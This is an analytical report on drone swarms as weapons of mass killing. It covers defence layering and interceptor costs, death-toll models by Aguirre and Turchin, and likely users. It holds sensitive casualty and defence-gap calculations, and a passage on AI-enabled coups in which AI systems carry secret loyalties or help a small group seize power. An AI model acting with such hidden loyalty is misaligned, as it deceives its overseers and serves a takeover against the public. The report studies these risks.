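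Real layers are rarely independent, because they often rely on the same sensors. If all three layers use one radar network that misses a tenth of the drones, 1,000 pass unseen. About 141 of the remaining 9,000 also get through, for a total of 1,141, about seven times as many as with independent layers. Human error can also make layers fail together. In January 2024 American troops in Jordan detected an approaching drone but dismissed it as "possibly birds or trash", according to The Washington Times (2025). The drone killed three soldiers and injured 40.

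The formula also assumes that p stays the same however many drones attack. But Spider's Web describes a modern radar that can track about 1,000 objects, so an attack by 10,000 drones could overload it. The radar's detection range is 2.7 to 11.4 kilometres, depending on the drone's size. If the smallest drones flew at 11 metres per second, it would give only about four minutes' warning.

Defences fail more abruptly when they run out of interceptors. Suppose a defender has 2,000 interceptors, each with a 60 percent chance of stopping a drone. Against 1,000 drones, the defender can send two at each, and about 160 get through. Once there are more than 2,000 drones, the defender has no interceptors for the extra ones, so they all get through. Against 10,000 drones, the interceptors stop about 1,200 and the other 8,800 get through.

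Ukraine already has too few interceptors for ballistic missiles. On 7 November 2026 it stopped only four of 36, which Zelensky blamed on a shortage of interceptors for the American Patriot system. Delo.ua reports that deliveries under a proposed sale of 500 more might not begin until the end of 2030. The United States is short of interceptors too. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2026 that the country had lost between half and two-thirds of its missile interceptors since June 2025.

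Interceptor drones are much easier to replace. Ukraine's procurement agency supplied nearly 950 a day in December 2025, according to *Nearly 950 interceptor drones day for Armed Forces*, enough for a stock of nearly 95,000 in a hundred days. The interceptors would also have to be in the right place, with enough pilots to fly them. Russia launched an average of 273 drones a day in the last full week of November 2026. A single attack with 100,000 drones would equal about a year of launches at that rate.

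### The cost of stopping each drone

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop one attacking weapon, divided by what that weapon cost. Military Times puts the price of a Shahed drone at $35,000, a Patriot missile at over $3 million, a missile for the NASAMS air-defence system at slightly over $1 million, and an interceptor drone at $3,000 to $5,000. The table also includes a small attack drone at an assumed $500.

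| Defence | Cost per drone stopped | Ratio against a Shahed | Ratio against a $500 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, one missile per kill | $3 million | 86 | 6,000 |
| NASAMS, one missile per kill | $1 million | 29 | 2,000 |
| $4,000 interceptor, 60% success | $6,700 | 0.19 | 13 |
| $4,000 interceptor, one kill per 4.2 flights | Up to $16,800 | 0.48 | 34 |

The last row is an upper limit because an interceptor that misses may be able to land and fly again. None of the rows includes the cost of radar, crews or maintenance. In a hypothetical example, Delo.ua adds $400,000 for such costs to the price of 200 interceptors at $10,000 each. If they destroy 100 jet-powered Shaheds, each kill costs $24,000.

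Interceptor drones cost less than the Shaheds they stop, mainly because Shaheds are expensive. Against small drones that cost a few hundred dollars each, the same interceptors would put the defender at a cost disadvantage. A microwave weapon might reverse that if it could disable dozens of drones with each pulse, but nobody has published a reliable cost per kill from combat.

A defender can also have good reason to spend more than the attacker. According to Delo.ua, an extra layer of defence that cuts the chance of a $2 million loss from 20 percent to 15 percent is worth up to $100,000 per attack. Governments would pay far more to save lives. Stopping 100,000 drones at $6,700 each would cost $670 million, which a large country could afford. The bigger difficulty is that the attacker chooses where to strike, so the defender may have to buy enough protection for every city.

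### What happens when both sides buy more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when an attacker and a defender increase their spending in proportion. They use a function F(A, D), the attacker's expected success when the attacker spends A and the defender spends D. If F rises as both grow, the growth favours the attacker, and if F falls, it favours the defender.

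One of their examples is a program with N security flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, while the defender independently finds and repairs D. The attacker can still expect to exploit this many:

A × (N − D) / N

Suppose the program has ten flaws. If the attacker and defender each find one, the attacker can expect to find 0.9 flaws that the defender missed. If each finds five, that number rises to 2.5. It falls back to 0.9 if each finds nine, and to zero if each finds all ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They expect it in ground invasions too, where small armies leave gaps in a long front and larger ones can fill them.

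They give four conditions that together produce this pattern:

- Full defensive cover at any point stops an attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point fully.
- At lower levels of investment, the attacker can find a weakly covered point.
- The whole attack fails if it fails everywhere, but achieves something significant if it succeeds anywhere.

Missile attacks probably do not meet the second condition. If A missiles attack a ship, D interceptors try to stop them, each interceptor hits with probability P, and each surviving missile hits with probability Q, the expected number of hits is:

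Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

This resembles the formula for layers, with D/A interceptors per missile instead of L layers. If P is 0.6, Q is 1 and the defender has one interceptor per missile, 100 missiles make 40 hits and 10,000 make 4,000. The number of hits keeps rising as both sides add missiles, because the interceptors would get in one another's way before they could form a wall around the ship.

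Garfinkel and Dafoe thought defensive drones might do better. Such drones could hover, coordinate closely and stop several attackers one after another, so enough of them might fill the air around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered it "plausible but far from certain" that growth would eventually favour the defender.

Ukraine's interceptors are still closer to missiles than to the defensive swarm in the model. A pilot steers each one at a single target, and a successful interception often destroys the interceptor too. Microwave weapons may fit the conditions better because one could protect everything within its range, if it works as advertised. Garfinkel and Dafoe did not analyse that case, and they warned that their result for swarms would matter less if guns or area weapons did most of the defending.

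The model also leaves out repeated attacks. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected the basic pattern to hold over several rounds, but had not examined this in depth. The assumption that both sides grow in proportion is also doubtful, because an attacker might secretly build a stockpile while the other side bought nothing. A later essay, *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, argues that technologies have no fixed balance between offence and defence, and that strategy and geopolitics matter more.

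### Bases, cities and scattered people

A military base is the easiest of these to defend. A microwave weapon with a range of one kilometre covers about three square kilometres, so a few could protect an airfield. Bases also have trained crews, and many have strong shelters. The CNAS report by Pettyjohn's team (2025) recommends passive protection such as shelters, because no air defence works completely all the time, and also calls for large stocks of interceptors. Even a well-armed target can have weak defences against drones. Kallenborn cites a model in which eight drones were enough to overwhelm an American destroyer, though electronic jamming greatly reduced the number of hits.

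Cities are much harder to defend. Kyiv covers about 840 square kilometres, so it would need at least 270 microwave weapons with a range of one kilometre, or 11 with a range of five. The real number would be higher because buildings block the beams. The pulses could also damage phones, cars and hospital equipment. Existing air defences do not stop every drone either. On the night of 2 November 2026, Ukraine stopped 154 of 193 attack drones, but strikes still hit 26 locations.

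An attacker could also avoid the outer layers by smuggling drones into the city and launching them there, much as Ukraine smuggled drones close to Russian air bases. Small drones have such short ranges that an attacker may have to launch from nearby. Police or customs officers would then have a chance to stop the attack before it began, and might intercept thousands of drones by seizing one lorry.

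No government could surround every village with guns and radars, so active defences do not meet the condition of covering every point when the population is dispersed. But the attacker would also need a launch site within a few kilometres of every village.

### Would billions of people have no protection?

Turchin argues in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* that billions of people would have no defence against a global drone attack and only a few thousand would have high-quality protection. He expects drones to enter bunkers through air ducts and says people could survive in their basements for only a few days. He therefore assumes that one drone could usually kill one person, but allows for hundreds of drones per death at bunkers, warships and military units with air defences.

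He underestimates how much ordinary buildings protect people. Kallenborn also expects civilians to have little protection, but most people already live behind walls, and a small drone cannot see through a wall or open a locked door. Nets over windows and doorways would help too, like the chicken wire Scharre suggested. Repeated attacks could tear holes in the nets, and larger drones might break in or fire from a distance, but either would require more drones or more expensive ones. There is no good public estimate of how many drones it would take to kill someone inside a closed house.

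Small drones also cannot stay in the air for long. Turchin gives them a battery life of around ten minutes. Even if each could fly for half an hour, keeping a city under continuous attack for three days would take 144 shifts. An attacker with a million drones could then keep only about 7,000 in the air at a time.

Drones could save power by landing. With its motors off, a drone with the Mini 5 Pro's battery could run a 2-watt camera and processor for about ten hours, but it would then have no energy left to fly. Recharging could extend the wait, but people could smash drones they found on the ground, and soldiers could clear the streets.

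Shelter works only if people have enough warning to reach it. People in tents, crowded slums or open fields may have nowhere to go, and everyone eventually needs water, food and medicine. Turchin's claim about basements would matter more if an attacker could keep sending new drones for weeks. Defenders would have to use the first few days to find the launch sites or restore safe supply routes.

Turchin also argues that defences cost more than attacks and always lag behind them, citing missile defence. Ukraine's shortage of Patriot missiles supports this, but its interceptor drones were cheap and reached mass production within months. Russia responded with more jet-powered Shaheds. Ukraine then raised the share of these it stopped from 66 percent in October to 77 percent in the week ending 28 November, according to military figures in UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of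 Russian drones*.

Ukraine could adapt because Russia attacked it night after night, and Ukrainian crews gained experience from each attack. But a surprise attack on many cities might last only hours. Unless governments had seen a smaller attack or discovered the stockpile beforehand, people would have to rely on existing protection, which in most places would be ordinary buildings.

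## How many people could such weapons kill?

Nobody has launched a mass attack with autonomous weapons, so every estimate of the death toll rests on assumptions, such as the price of a drone and the share of drones that would kill someone. Assumptions that give a believable estimate for one city can give an absurd one for the whole world, because a larger attack has to reach people who are farther away, better hidden and, after the first day, expecting it.

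### A city

In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Anthony Aguirre estimates the cost of killing 100,000 people. He supposes that factories could soon make small lethal drones for $100 each, that half of them would kill someone, and that delivery would double the cost:

cost per death = price × delivery factor / deaths per drone = $100 × 2 / 0.5 = $400

The attack would then take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million. Aguirre considers this about as cost-effective as a nuclear strike and far cheaper to develop.

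The war in Ukraine provides observed values for two of the three inputs. Small attack drones there cost a few hundred dollars, and Choussat (2026), of the Center for AI Safety, uses $500. In the autumn of 2026, Ukrainian crews flew about 4 to 25 strike missions for each soldier they killed.

Counting every drone supplied gives a worse ratio. Ukraine's defence minister said the armed forces obtained 3 million FPV drones in 2025 (Hubina, 2025, *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*). His successor claimed that drones killed or seriously injured more than 240,000 Russian soldiers that year (Kyiv Post, *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores, Announce Expansion Plans*). That is about 12.5 FPV drones per casualty. If 35 to 62 percent of the casualties died, a range given by President Zelensky's office, that is 20 to 36 drones per death.

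| Inputs | Drones per death | Cost per death | Cost of 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's own | 2 | $400 | $40 million |
| Price raised to $500 | 2 | $2,000 | $200 million |
| Ukrainian missions per death, at $100 a drone | 4 to 25 | $800 to $5,000 | $80 million to $500 million |
| Ukrainian missions per death, at $500 a drone | 4 to 25 | $4,000 to $25,000 | $400 million to $2.5 billion |
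| All FPV drones supplied in 2025, at $500 each | 20 to 36 | $20,000 to $36,000 | $2 billion to $3.6 billion |

All the rows keep Aguirre's assumption that delivery doubles the cost. No good observed value exists for this multiplier, because most Ukrainian drones take off a few kilometres from their targets. If delivery multiplied the cost by ten instead of two, every cost in the table would be five times as high.

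Aguirre's $400 is probably too low by a factor of at least ten at today's prices, although a surprise attack on a city would differ from the fighting in Ukraine. But even $3.6 billion is less than the United States pays for two destroyers, so cost alone would not stop a government from attacking a city this way.

Finding 100,000 people to kill would be harder. An American survey in the early 1990s found that people spent about 87 percent of their time in buildings and another 6 percent in vehicles. At that rate, about 210,000 people in a city of three million are outdoors at an average moment, and fewer at night. The attacker would have to kill nearly half of them before they could get inside.

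A critic who replied to Aguirre's essay online made the same point about time. A drone flying at 20 kilometres per hour takes half an hour to travel ten kilometres, while a warning can spread by phone within minutes. Aguirre answered that the critic assumed attackers would make little progress while defenders protected every vulnerable place. That is a fair reply to the critic's proposals for special equipment in crowded areas, but people can go indoors without a government programme.

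Choussat thinks buildings would offer less protection because cheap drones could soon search them. He argues that a government willing to kill indiscriminately would need little or no new technology to attack a whole city, and that ethics and other military priorities hold such weapons back more than engineering does. He also expects many survivors to die later because they could not safely leave home for food or medical care. He gives no death toll, and no public evidence shows that cheap drones can search thousands of occupied buildings by themselves.

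The attack that Choussat considers closest is lethal but not selective. Aguirre's weapon is supposed to be both, but his $400 figure doesn't include the cost of finding the victims. If the intended victims were 2 percent of a city's population and nobody knew where they were, a drone would have to examine about 50 people on average to find one of them, and most small drones would run out of power before then.

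According to Maas and colleagues, Kallenborn thinks swarms could kill as many people as the atomic bombs of 1945. That is conceivable if a government with millions of drones attacked a very large city. At the Ukrainian rates, a single container of drones would kill far fewer.

### A global catastrophe

At the Ukrainian rates, causing a global catastrophe of at least a million deaths across several regions would take 4 million to 25 million drones. At $500 each, doubled to cover delivery, they would cost $4 billion to $25 billion.

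In 2023, Maas and colleagues argued that autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause such a catastrophe in the near term. They doubted that anyone could make enough of them, and they thought existing weapons of mass destruction would probably be cheaper per person killed. They also saw little reason for states to build such a fleet when those states already had similarly or more destructive weapons.

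Their argument about production has held up worst. They cited a 2019 estimate by Janes, a defence publisher, that the world would buy just over 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. Ukraine alone received 3 million FPV drones in 2025, 1,500 times the forecast for attack drones. Janes was probably counting larger and more expensive aircraft. But even among long-range attack drones, Russia launched 6,473 Shaheds at Ukraine in October 2026 alone, more than three times the forecast for the decade.

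Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* puts the country's output at 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, with 7 million planned for 2026. TechRadar's later *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* raises the 2026 figure to 10 million, with a rise to 20 million to follow. If these figures are even roughly right, one country at war can make enough small drones for the lower estimate in a year and for the higher one in a few years.

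Maas and colleagues partly foresaw this. They noted that consumers bought about five million drones in 2020 and acknowledged that an attack on a global scale could become feasible if all commercial supply chains switched to making weapons. They also expected a state preparing to fight an equally powerful one might greatly increase production. Ukraine and Russia have since done so, using many civilian parts.

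The forecast was wrong about numbers, but Maas and colleagues had in mind autonomous weapons that could kill at a useful distance, which differ from the drones used in Ukraine. Most FPV drones need a pilot and cannot fly far, while Shaheds usually attack fixed targets. Nobody is known to mass-produce a cheap drone that travels far and finds people by itself.

Their argument about cost is stronger. They cite a price of $48.5 million for an American Minuteman III missile with three warheads. If each warhead killed 200,000 people, Aguirre's figure for a strike on San Francisco, the missile would cost about $81 per death. The Ukrainian figures for drones are roughly 50 to 300 times as high, and even Aguirre's $400 is about five times as high.

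This comparison leaves out the cost of developing nuclear weapons, which runs to billions of dollars. A government that already has them would gain little by buying drones for killing on the same scale, but a government without them could find drones much cheaper overall. Drones also depend less on tightly controlled materials than nuclear weapons do, as Maas and colleagues point out. The availability of rival weapons is therefore a good reason to doubt that the nine nuclear-armed states would build such a fleet for mass killing, but a weaker reason to doubt that anyone else would.

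A global attack is also harder than a large national one because it must strike several regions. Suppose an attacker wanted to kill 20,000 people in each of 50 cities. The discovery of one launch site could warn the other cities. If each city's site had an independent 2 percent chance of being discovered beforehand, the chance that all 50 would stay hidden would be 0.98^50, or about 36 percent.

A government attacking people inside its own borders would not face this difficulty. Maas and colleagues call for more research on mass repression and genocide. They also consider attacks on critical infrastructure, which could kill people indirectly, but doubt that such attacks would require autonomous weapons or cause a million deaths.

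Their conclusion still looks right for the next few years, although limited factory capacity is no longer the main reason. An attacker would have to make millions of drones work without pilots, deliver them secretly to several continents and get them past any defences.

### Turchin's model of extinction

In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018), Alexey Turchin asked how many drones it would take to kill everyone. He began with a deliberately oversimplified model in which the drones were perfectly effective and people had no defences. He rounded the world's population up to ten billion and assumed one drone per person, at $30 each, the price of the cheapest camera drones on sale. The fleet would cost $300 billion, not counting delivery, which he thought was more than even a superpower could afford.

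He then worked backwards from what a superpower might pay. The largest military projects, such as new American nuclear submarines, cost more than $100 billion over several years, so he used $100 billion as a limit. At that limit, ten billion drones could cost no more than $10 each.

Turchin thought mass production could reduce the price further. He used a manufacturing cost calculator in which making 1,000 times as many drones cuts the price of each by a factor of seven. A drone with a bulk price of just under $10 would then cost about $1.30. The price falls by about 18 percent each time total production doubles. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse report a similar rate for solar panels, around 20 percent, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

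However, the result depends heavily on the starting price. A $500 drone would need a 50-fold price cut to reach $10. If the price falls 18 to 20 percent each time cumulative production doubles, that takes 17 to 20 doublings. Ukraine made about 7 million drones from 2023 to 2025, so it would have to make at least a trillion before the price fell that far. A much simpler drone could start closer to $10, but it would be less capable than Ukraine's.

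Turchin turned the main objections to his scenario into conditions for a global catastrophic risk. None is clearly met today.

| Turchin's condition | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A drone costs less than $10, and perhaps less than $1 | Small attack drones cost hundreds of dollars |
| Drones can travel more than 1,000 km, perhaps on larger carriers | A 250-gram drone flies about 20 km; larger drones fly farther at much higher cost |
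| Defences lag, and drones outnumber the people they are to kill | Defences lag in some places; yearly output is a tiny fraction of the world's population |
| Armed forces want fleets able to kill civilians on a huge scale | They buy millions of drones for battle; there is no public evidence of a fleet for this purpose |
| Superintelligence arrives at least several years after drones have small, capable AI | Unknown |

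The last condition is that someone builds the drones before the arrival of superintelligence, by which Turchin means AI far more capable than people. If superintelligence came first, the world would have changed too much for his scenario to apply.

Advanced AI might instead make enormous fleets easier to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI and robots could run factories that build more factories, with little human labour to slow them down. In one illustrative case, the number of automated factories doubles about every two and a half years. If drone output grew at that pace from ten million a year, it would exceed ten billion a year after about 25 years. They think much faster growth is possible, but nobody has shown that an economy can grow in this way. The same factories could also build more defences and more nuclear warheads.

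Turchin thought drones alone were unlikely to cause human extinction and put the chance at about 1 percent. In his scenario, armies build huge stockpiles of drones and someone mistakenly orders an attack on everybody. He gave no time period or calculation for the estimate, so it is a personal judgement.

His forecast that technology could allow tens of billions of small military drones in the 2020s already looks far too high. Ukraine's highest figure for 2026 is ten million, a thousandth of ten billion.

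### The last survivors

Turchin's model also assumes that every drone kills a different person. Suppose instead that the drones attack people at random, and that each attack is enough to kill a person in the open. Some people would be attacked several times, and others not at all.

If A attacks fall at random on a population P, any one person has a probability of 1 − 1/P of escaping each attack. The chance of escaping all of them is (1 − 1/P)^A, which is very close to e^(−A/P) for a large population. The fraction killed, f, is therefore 1 − e^(−A/P), and the number of effective attacks needed is:

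A = −P ln(1 − f)

With as many effective attacks as people, about 37 percent of people would survive. Turchin's ten billion perfect drones would leave 3.7 billion of his ten billion people alive. The table applies the formula to a population of eight billion.

| Share killed | Effective attacks per person | Total effective attacks | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 5.5 billion | 4 billion |
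| 90% | 2.3 | 18 billion | 800 million |
| 99% | 4.6 | 37 billion | 80 million |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 55 billion | 8 million |
| All but one person, on average | 22.8 | 182 billion | 1 |

Each tenfold cut in the number of survivors takes another 18 billion attacks, so reducing 80 survivors to 8 would take as many attacks as killing the first 7.2 billion people. Most estimates of the world's population when farming began range from one million to ten million, so the eight million survivors in the fourth row could be enough for humanity to continue, if they could feed themselves and reach one another.

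The number of drones would be larger still, because many attacks fail. At the Ukrainian rate of 4 to 25 missions per death, 55 billion effective attacks would take between 220 billion and 1.4 trillion drones. The world buys little more than a billion smartphones a year. At $500 each, even the lower number would cost $110 trillion, about as much as the world economy produces in a year. At $10 each, it would cost $2.2 trillion, more than 20 times Turchin's limit.

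Coordination could make many of these attacks unnecessary. If the drones kept a perfect record of who was dead and never attacked the same person twice, killing 99.9 percent of people would take just under one effective attack per person instead of 6.9. But the drones would still have to find the survivors. If a fleet searches at random and keeps the same number of drones in the air, cutting the survivors from 800 to 80 takes as long as cutting them from eight billion to 800 million. Coordination would also require worldwide communication, which would be difficult during a war.

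Shelter and remoteness would help people much more than random luck. Suppose that 90 percent of people are in the open, 9 percent have shelter that makes an attack on them a tenth as likely to succeed, and 1 percent live so remotely that it is only a hundredth as likely to succeed. The surviving fraction after 6.9 attacks per person is:

0.9e^(−6.9) + 0.09e^(−0.69) + 0.01e^(−0.069) ≈ 0.055

About 440 million people would survive, instead of 8 million. Killing 99.9 percent would now take about 230 attacks per person, or 1.8 trillion in all, because the attacker would have to use most of them in places where they rarely worked. These percentages are illustrative, and more people would take shelter as soon as they knew about the attack. If even 10,000 people were completely out of reach, no number of drones would kill everyone.

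Turchin suggests that drones might be unable to reach the crews of nuclear submarines, which can stay submerged for six months or more, or people on the most remote islands. He adds that only a few people would survive in such places and that they would have to rebuild civilisation from scratch. He is less hopeful about bunkers, because other weapons would probably target them in a war.

The calculation covers only people the drones kill directly. Famine, untreated disease and fighting among survivors could kill many more, particularly where farming and transport had stopped. Collapse seems more plausible with these deaths included than from the table alone. People who already grew their own food far from cities would be less likely to die from these causes, and they are also among the hardest for drones to reach.

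In an attack on everybody, the weapon would only have to recognise human beings, not choose among them, so the combination of lethality and precision that worries Aguirre would no longer matter.

### Nuclear weapons and pathogens

A drone that destroys itself when it attacks usually kills at most one person, so the number of drones needed grows at least as fast as the number of deaths. In practice it would grow faster, because the people who are easiest to kill would die first and each later death would take more drones on average.

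Five nuclear warheads that each killed 200,000 people would cause a million deaths. Killing as many people with drones would take 4 million to 25 million of them at the rates seen in Ukraine. Nuclear weapons have diminishing returns. The area a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb eight times as powerful destroys about four times the area. Once an attacker has struck the largest cities, each further warhead would also kill fewer people. The effects of a large nuclear war on food and climate could still kill far more people than the explosions.

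A contagious pathogen multiplies in its victims, so the number of deaths need not depend on how much the attacker made. An outbreak can grow very quickly while each infected person infects more than one other, but it slows as people become immune or avoid one another. It may also spread to the attacker's own side. Turchin thought biological weapons might cost thousands of times less than drones for the same number of deaths, but that superpowers would rely on them less because they are hard to control.

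According to Maas and colleagues, a 1969 UN study estimated that causing one civilian casualty per square kilometre cost about $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons, $600 with chemical weapons and $1 with biological weapons. The unit mixes casualties with area, so these figures cannot be compared with Aguirre's cost per death. Maas and colleagues warn that the estimates are probably well out of date.

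Drones are therefore a poor choice for an attacker who only wants the most deaths for the money. Their advantage is that an attacker could limit the attack to one city or group, stop it, and occupy the buildings afterwards.

Turchin expected the three kinds of weapon to add to one another's effects in a world war. Nuclear weapons would strike cities and bunkers, diseases could spread to remote populations, and drones could hunt people who were scattered or only lightly protected. Together they might kill people who would have survived any one of them alone, although he did not calculate how many.

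### Estimates since 2018

Turchin's estimate of 1 percent still seems to be the only published probability of extinction from drone swarms, and later writers have mostly avoided giving numbers. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a large hangar could hold one insect-sized drone for every person on Earth. Their comparison covers storage, but not how to power the drones, deliver them or find survivors.

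Several reports consider other dangers greater than direct mass killing by autonomous weapons. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) names AI in nuclear command systems as the most serious long-term risk from military AI. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written for charitable donors, calls autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier" that could make wars between great powers more likely or more dangerous. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) considers the spread of drone swarms to smaller armed groups, but notes that terrorists may care more about local aims than about killing as many people as possible.

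Aguirre may hold a similar view about the largest death tolls. In a reply below his essay, a commenter who appears to be Aguirre shares the intuition that, in the medium term, autonomous weapons would threaten a global catastrophe mainly by escalating a conflict into nuclear war, unless they could copy themselves.

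## Who would build or use such a weapon, and why?

At the rates seen in Ukraine, drones cost far more per death than nuclear warheads, so anyone who built a fleet of them for mass killing would probably want something besides a high death toll. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Anthony Aguirre points out that such weapons could pick out their victims and would leave a city "relatively undamaged and quickly inhabitable". A state that wanted territory would value the intact city, while a government that wanted to kill some of its own people would value being able to choose the victims.

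### States at war

Aguirre thinks states would be much more likely to use these weapons than other WMD, partly because a conqueror would take over working ports, factories and houses.

The neutron bomb had a similar attraction. It was a small nuclear weapon that killed mainly by radiation, and American planners wanted it to kill Soviet tank crews in West Germany without flattening nearby towns. Critics called it a weapon that killed people and spared property. President Jimmy Carter postponed production in 1978, Ronald Reagan resumed it in 1981, and the United States retired the weapon in the 1990s without using it. The wish to spare buildings was enough reason to build the weapon but not to use it. Drones might be used more readily because governments might treat them as ordinary weapons, whereas any use of a neutron bomb could have started a nuclear war.

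Most conquerors want the population alive, to work and pay taxes. But a state that wants the land without its people would not have to kill everyone, because killing some could make the rest flee. The war in Bosnia from 1992 to 1995 killed about 100,000 people and drove some two million from their homes. Selective killing could empty a region with far fewer drones than inhabitants.

Choussat thinks great powers would gain little from drones designed for mass killing. The drones might help deter an invasion of Taiwan, carry out assassinations or keep up with a rival's drones, but they would not change the balance between nuclear states. He expects such drones to tempt weaker "rogue" states that want a deterrent. Chemical weapons are hard to spread across a whole city, yet people fear them so much that using them invites severe retaliation. A biological weapon could infect the country that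 released it, but he argues that a drone fleet could besiege one city and stay there.

The fleet might still make a poor deterrent. A government has to reveal a weapon for it to deter anyone, and an enemy who knew about the drones could buy nets, interceptors and microwave weapons. Using the fleet against a nuclear-armed country would also risk nuclear retaliation.

Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War but did not use it against one another on the battlefield. Historians usually give fear of retaliation as one reason. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China, both against armies that could not respond with gas. If drones followed this pattern, the people in most danger would be those who could not retaliate.

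A state that wants to massacre civilians can already do so with conventional weapons. A reader's comment on *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, another version of Choussat's article, points out that these weapons could destroy whole countries if states used them indiscriminately. The commenter thinks the laws and norms that discourage this would also cover drones, but adds that states may not uphold them.

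### Governments that attack their own people

Civilians can rarely retaliate against their own government. State forces committed 35 percent of the world's recorded violence against civilians in 2025, up from 20 percent in 2020, according to *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), by the conflict monitor ACLED. Myanmar's military accounted for nearly a third of the violence that state forces committed against their own citizens. These governments already have rifles, artillery and aircraft, so the question is what autonomous weapons would add.

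Aguirre argues that being able to attack only people "identified as worthy of killing" would help quiet the moral qualms that discourage mass killing. Officials who approve a list of names, or a description of an ethnic group's dress, can tell themselves that everyone who fits it is an enemy. Selectivity could also reduce opposition from people who are not targeted. Shelling a rebellious district kills some of the government's supporters and frightens the rest, but a selective attack gives people who know they are not targets less reason to protest.

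Recognition errors would weaken that reassurance. The Future of Life Institute notes that facial recognition makes more mistakes with women and people of colour. A government hunting a minority might not try hard to correct such mistakes, because many of the people it killed in error would belong to the same minority.

Autonomous weapons would remove the restraint that comes from people's moral reluctance to kill, but it is hard to know how strong that restraint is. It was real but weak in Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 men that murdered some 1,500 Jews at Józefów in Poland in July 1942. The commander offered beforehand to excuse men who did not feel up to it, and only about a dozen accepted at once. The historian Christopher Browning, who studied the battalion, estimated that between 10 and 20 percent eventually avoided the shooting or stopped. Most of the men killed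 people face to face even though they could have declined. Such distress as the men felt still mattered to the Nazi leadership, and the strain on shooters was one reason the SS turned to gas.

Autonomous weapons could also remove the need for soldiers who might refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of others, such as soldiers and officials. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do that work instead. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, also discusses this dependence on others in an interview by Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

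Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways people could use AI to seize power. Leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to the law. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve the state. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a takeover or develop weapons. They do not think a whole army would have to be automated, because past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. A ruler who orders a massacre depends on soldiers just as the leader of a coup does.

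People have sometimes stopped repression by refusing to carry it out. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany while thousands of police and soldiers stood ready. Local officials held the police and soldiers back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. In August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days of its start.

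*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, covers 323 resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Campaigns were more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected, and soldiers are more willing to defect if the crowd is unarmed and may include their relatives. Some defections may be a result of a campaign's approaching success rather than a cause of it, because soldiers also desert governments they expect to fall.

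When soldiers have refused orders, governments have often found others who would obey. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese leadership removed him and used other commanders, and the army killed at least several hundred people. In Syria, tens of thousands of soldiers deserted after 2011, but President Bashar al-Assad relied on units from his own religious minority and on foreign militias, and held power until December 2024.

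Rulers without such a loyal group would gain the most from autonomous weapons. These rulers would still depend on the people who maintained the weapons and controlled the software. There would be far fewer of them than soldiers in an army, so a ruler could watch them closely and pay them well. But each would have more power than a soldier who deserts, since one engineer might be able to disable the whole fleet.

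### Terrorist and criminal groups

Many armed groups already use drones, though usually a few at a time. ACLED counts 469 non-state groups that used them in at least one attack in the five years to 2025, including 58 that first did so in 2025. More than 90 percent of non-state drone attacks take place in the Middle East and North Africa, according to *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025).

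Drone attacks are also increasing quickly elsewhere. The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) reports that ACLED counted one attack in Colombia in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025. Colombia's defence ministry counted 333 in 2025, more than twice as many, so the total is less certain than the upward trend. In Africa, analysts recorded nearly 60 insurgent drone attacks in 2025, almost three times as many as the year before, according to ADF Magazine. The al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM and a Malian separatist group carried out more than half of the 2025 attacks.

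The number of drones and deaths in individual attacks varies widely:

| Attack | Drones | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Islamic State, Mosul, 2016 | 12 overhead at one point | No separate count |
| Hamas, Gaza border, October 2023 | A first wave against cameras and watchtowers | About 1,200 in the whole attack, nearly all by gunmen |
| Unclaimed, military academy in Homs, Syria, October 2023 | Several | 89, according to Syria's health ministry |
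| Houthis, Red Sea, January 2024 | At least 18, with three missiles | None |
| Islamic State West Africa Province, Nigeria, October 2025 | Number not published | Five soldiers, in four attacks that also involved ground fighters |

The Mosul figure comes from an American general quoted in *Swarming Terror* (Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek, 2022). HSToday's *From Autonomy to Swarms* describes the Houthi attack, in which American and British forces shot down everything launched. The Nigerian army killed 50 of the attackers in October 2025, according to ADF Magazine's *Drone Terror Rising* (2026).

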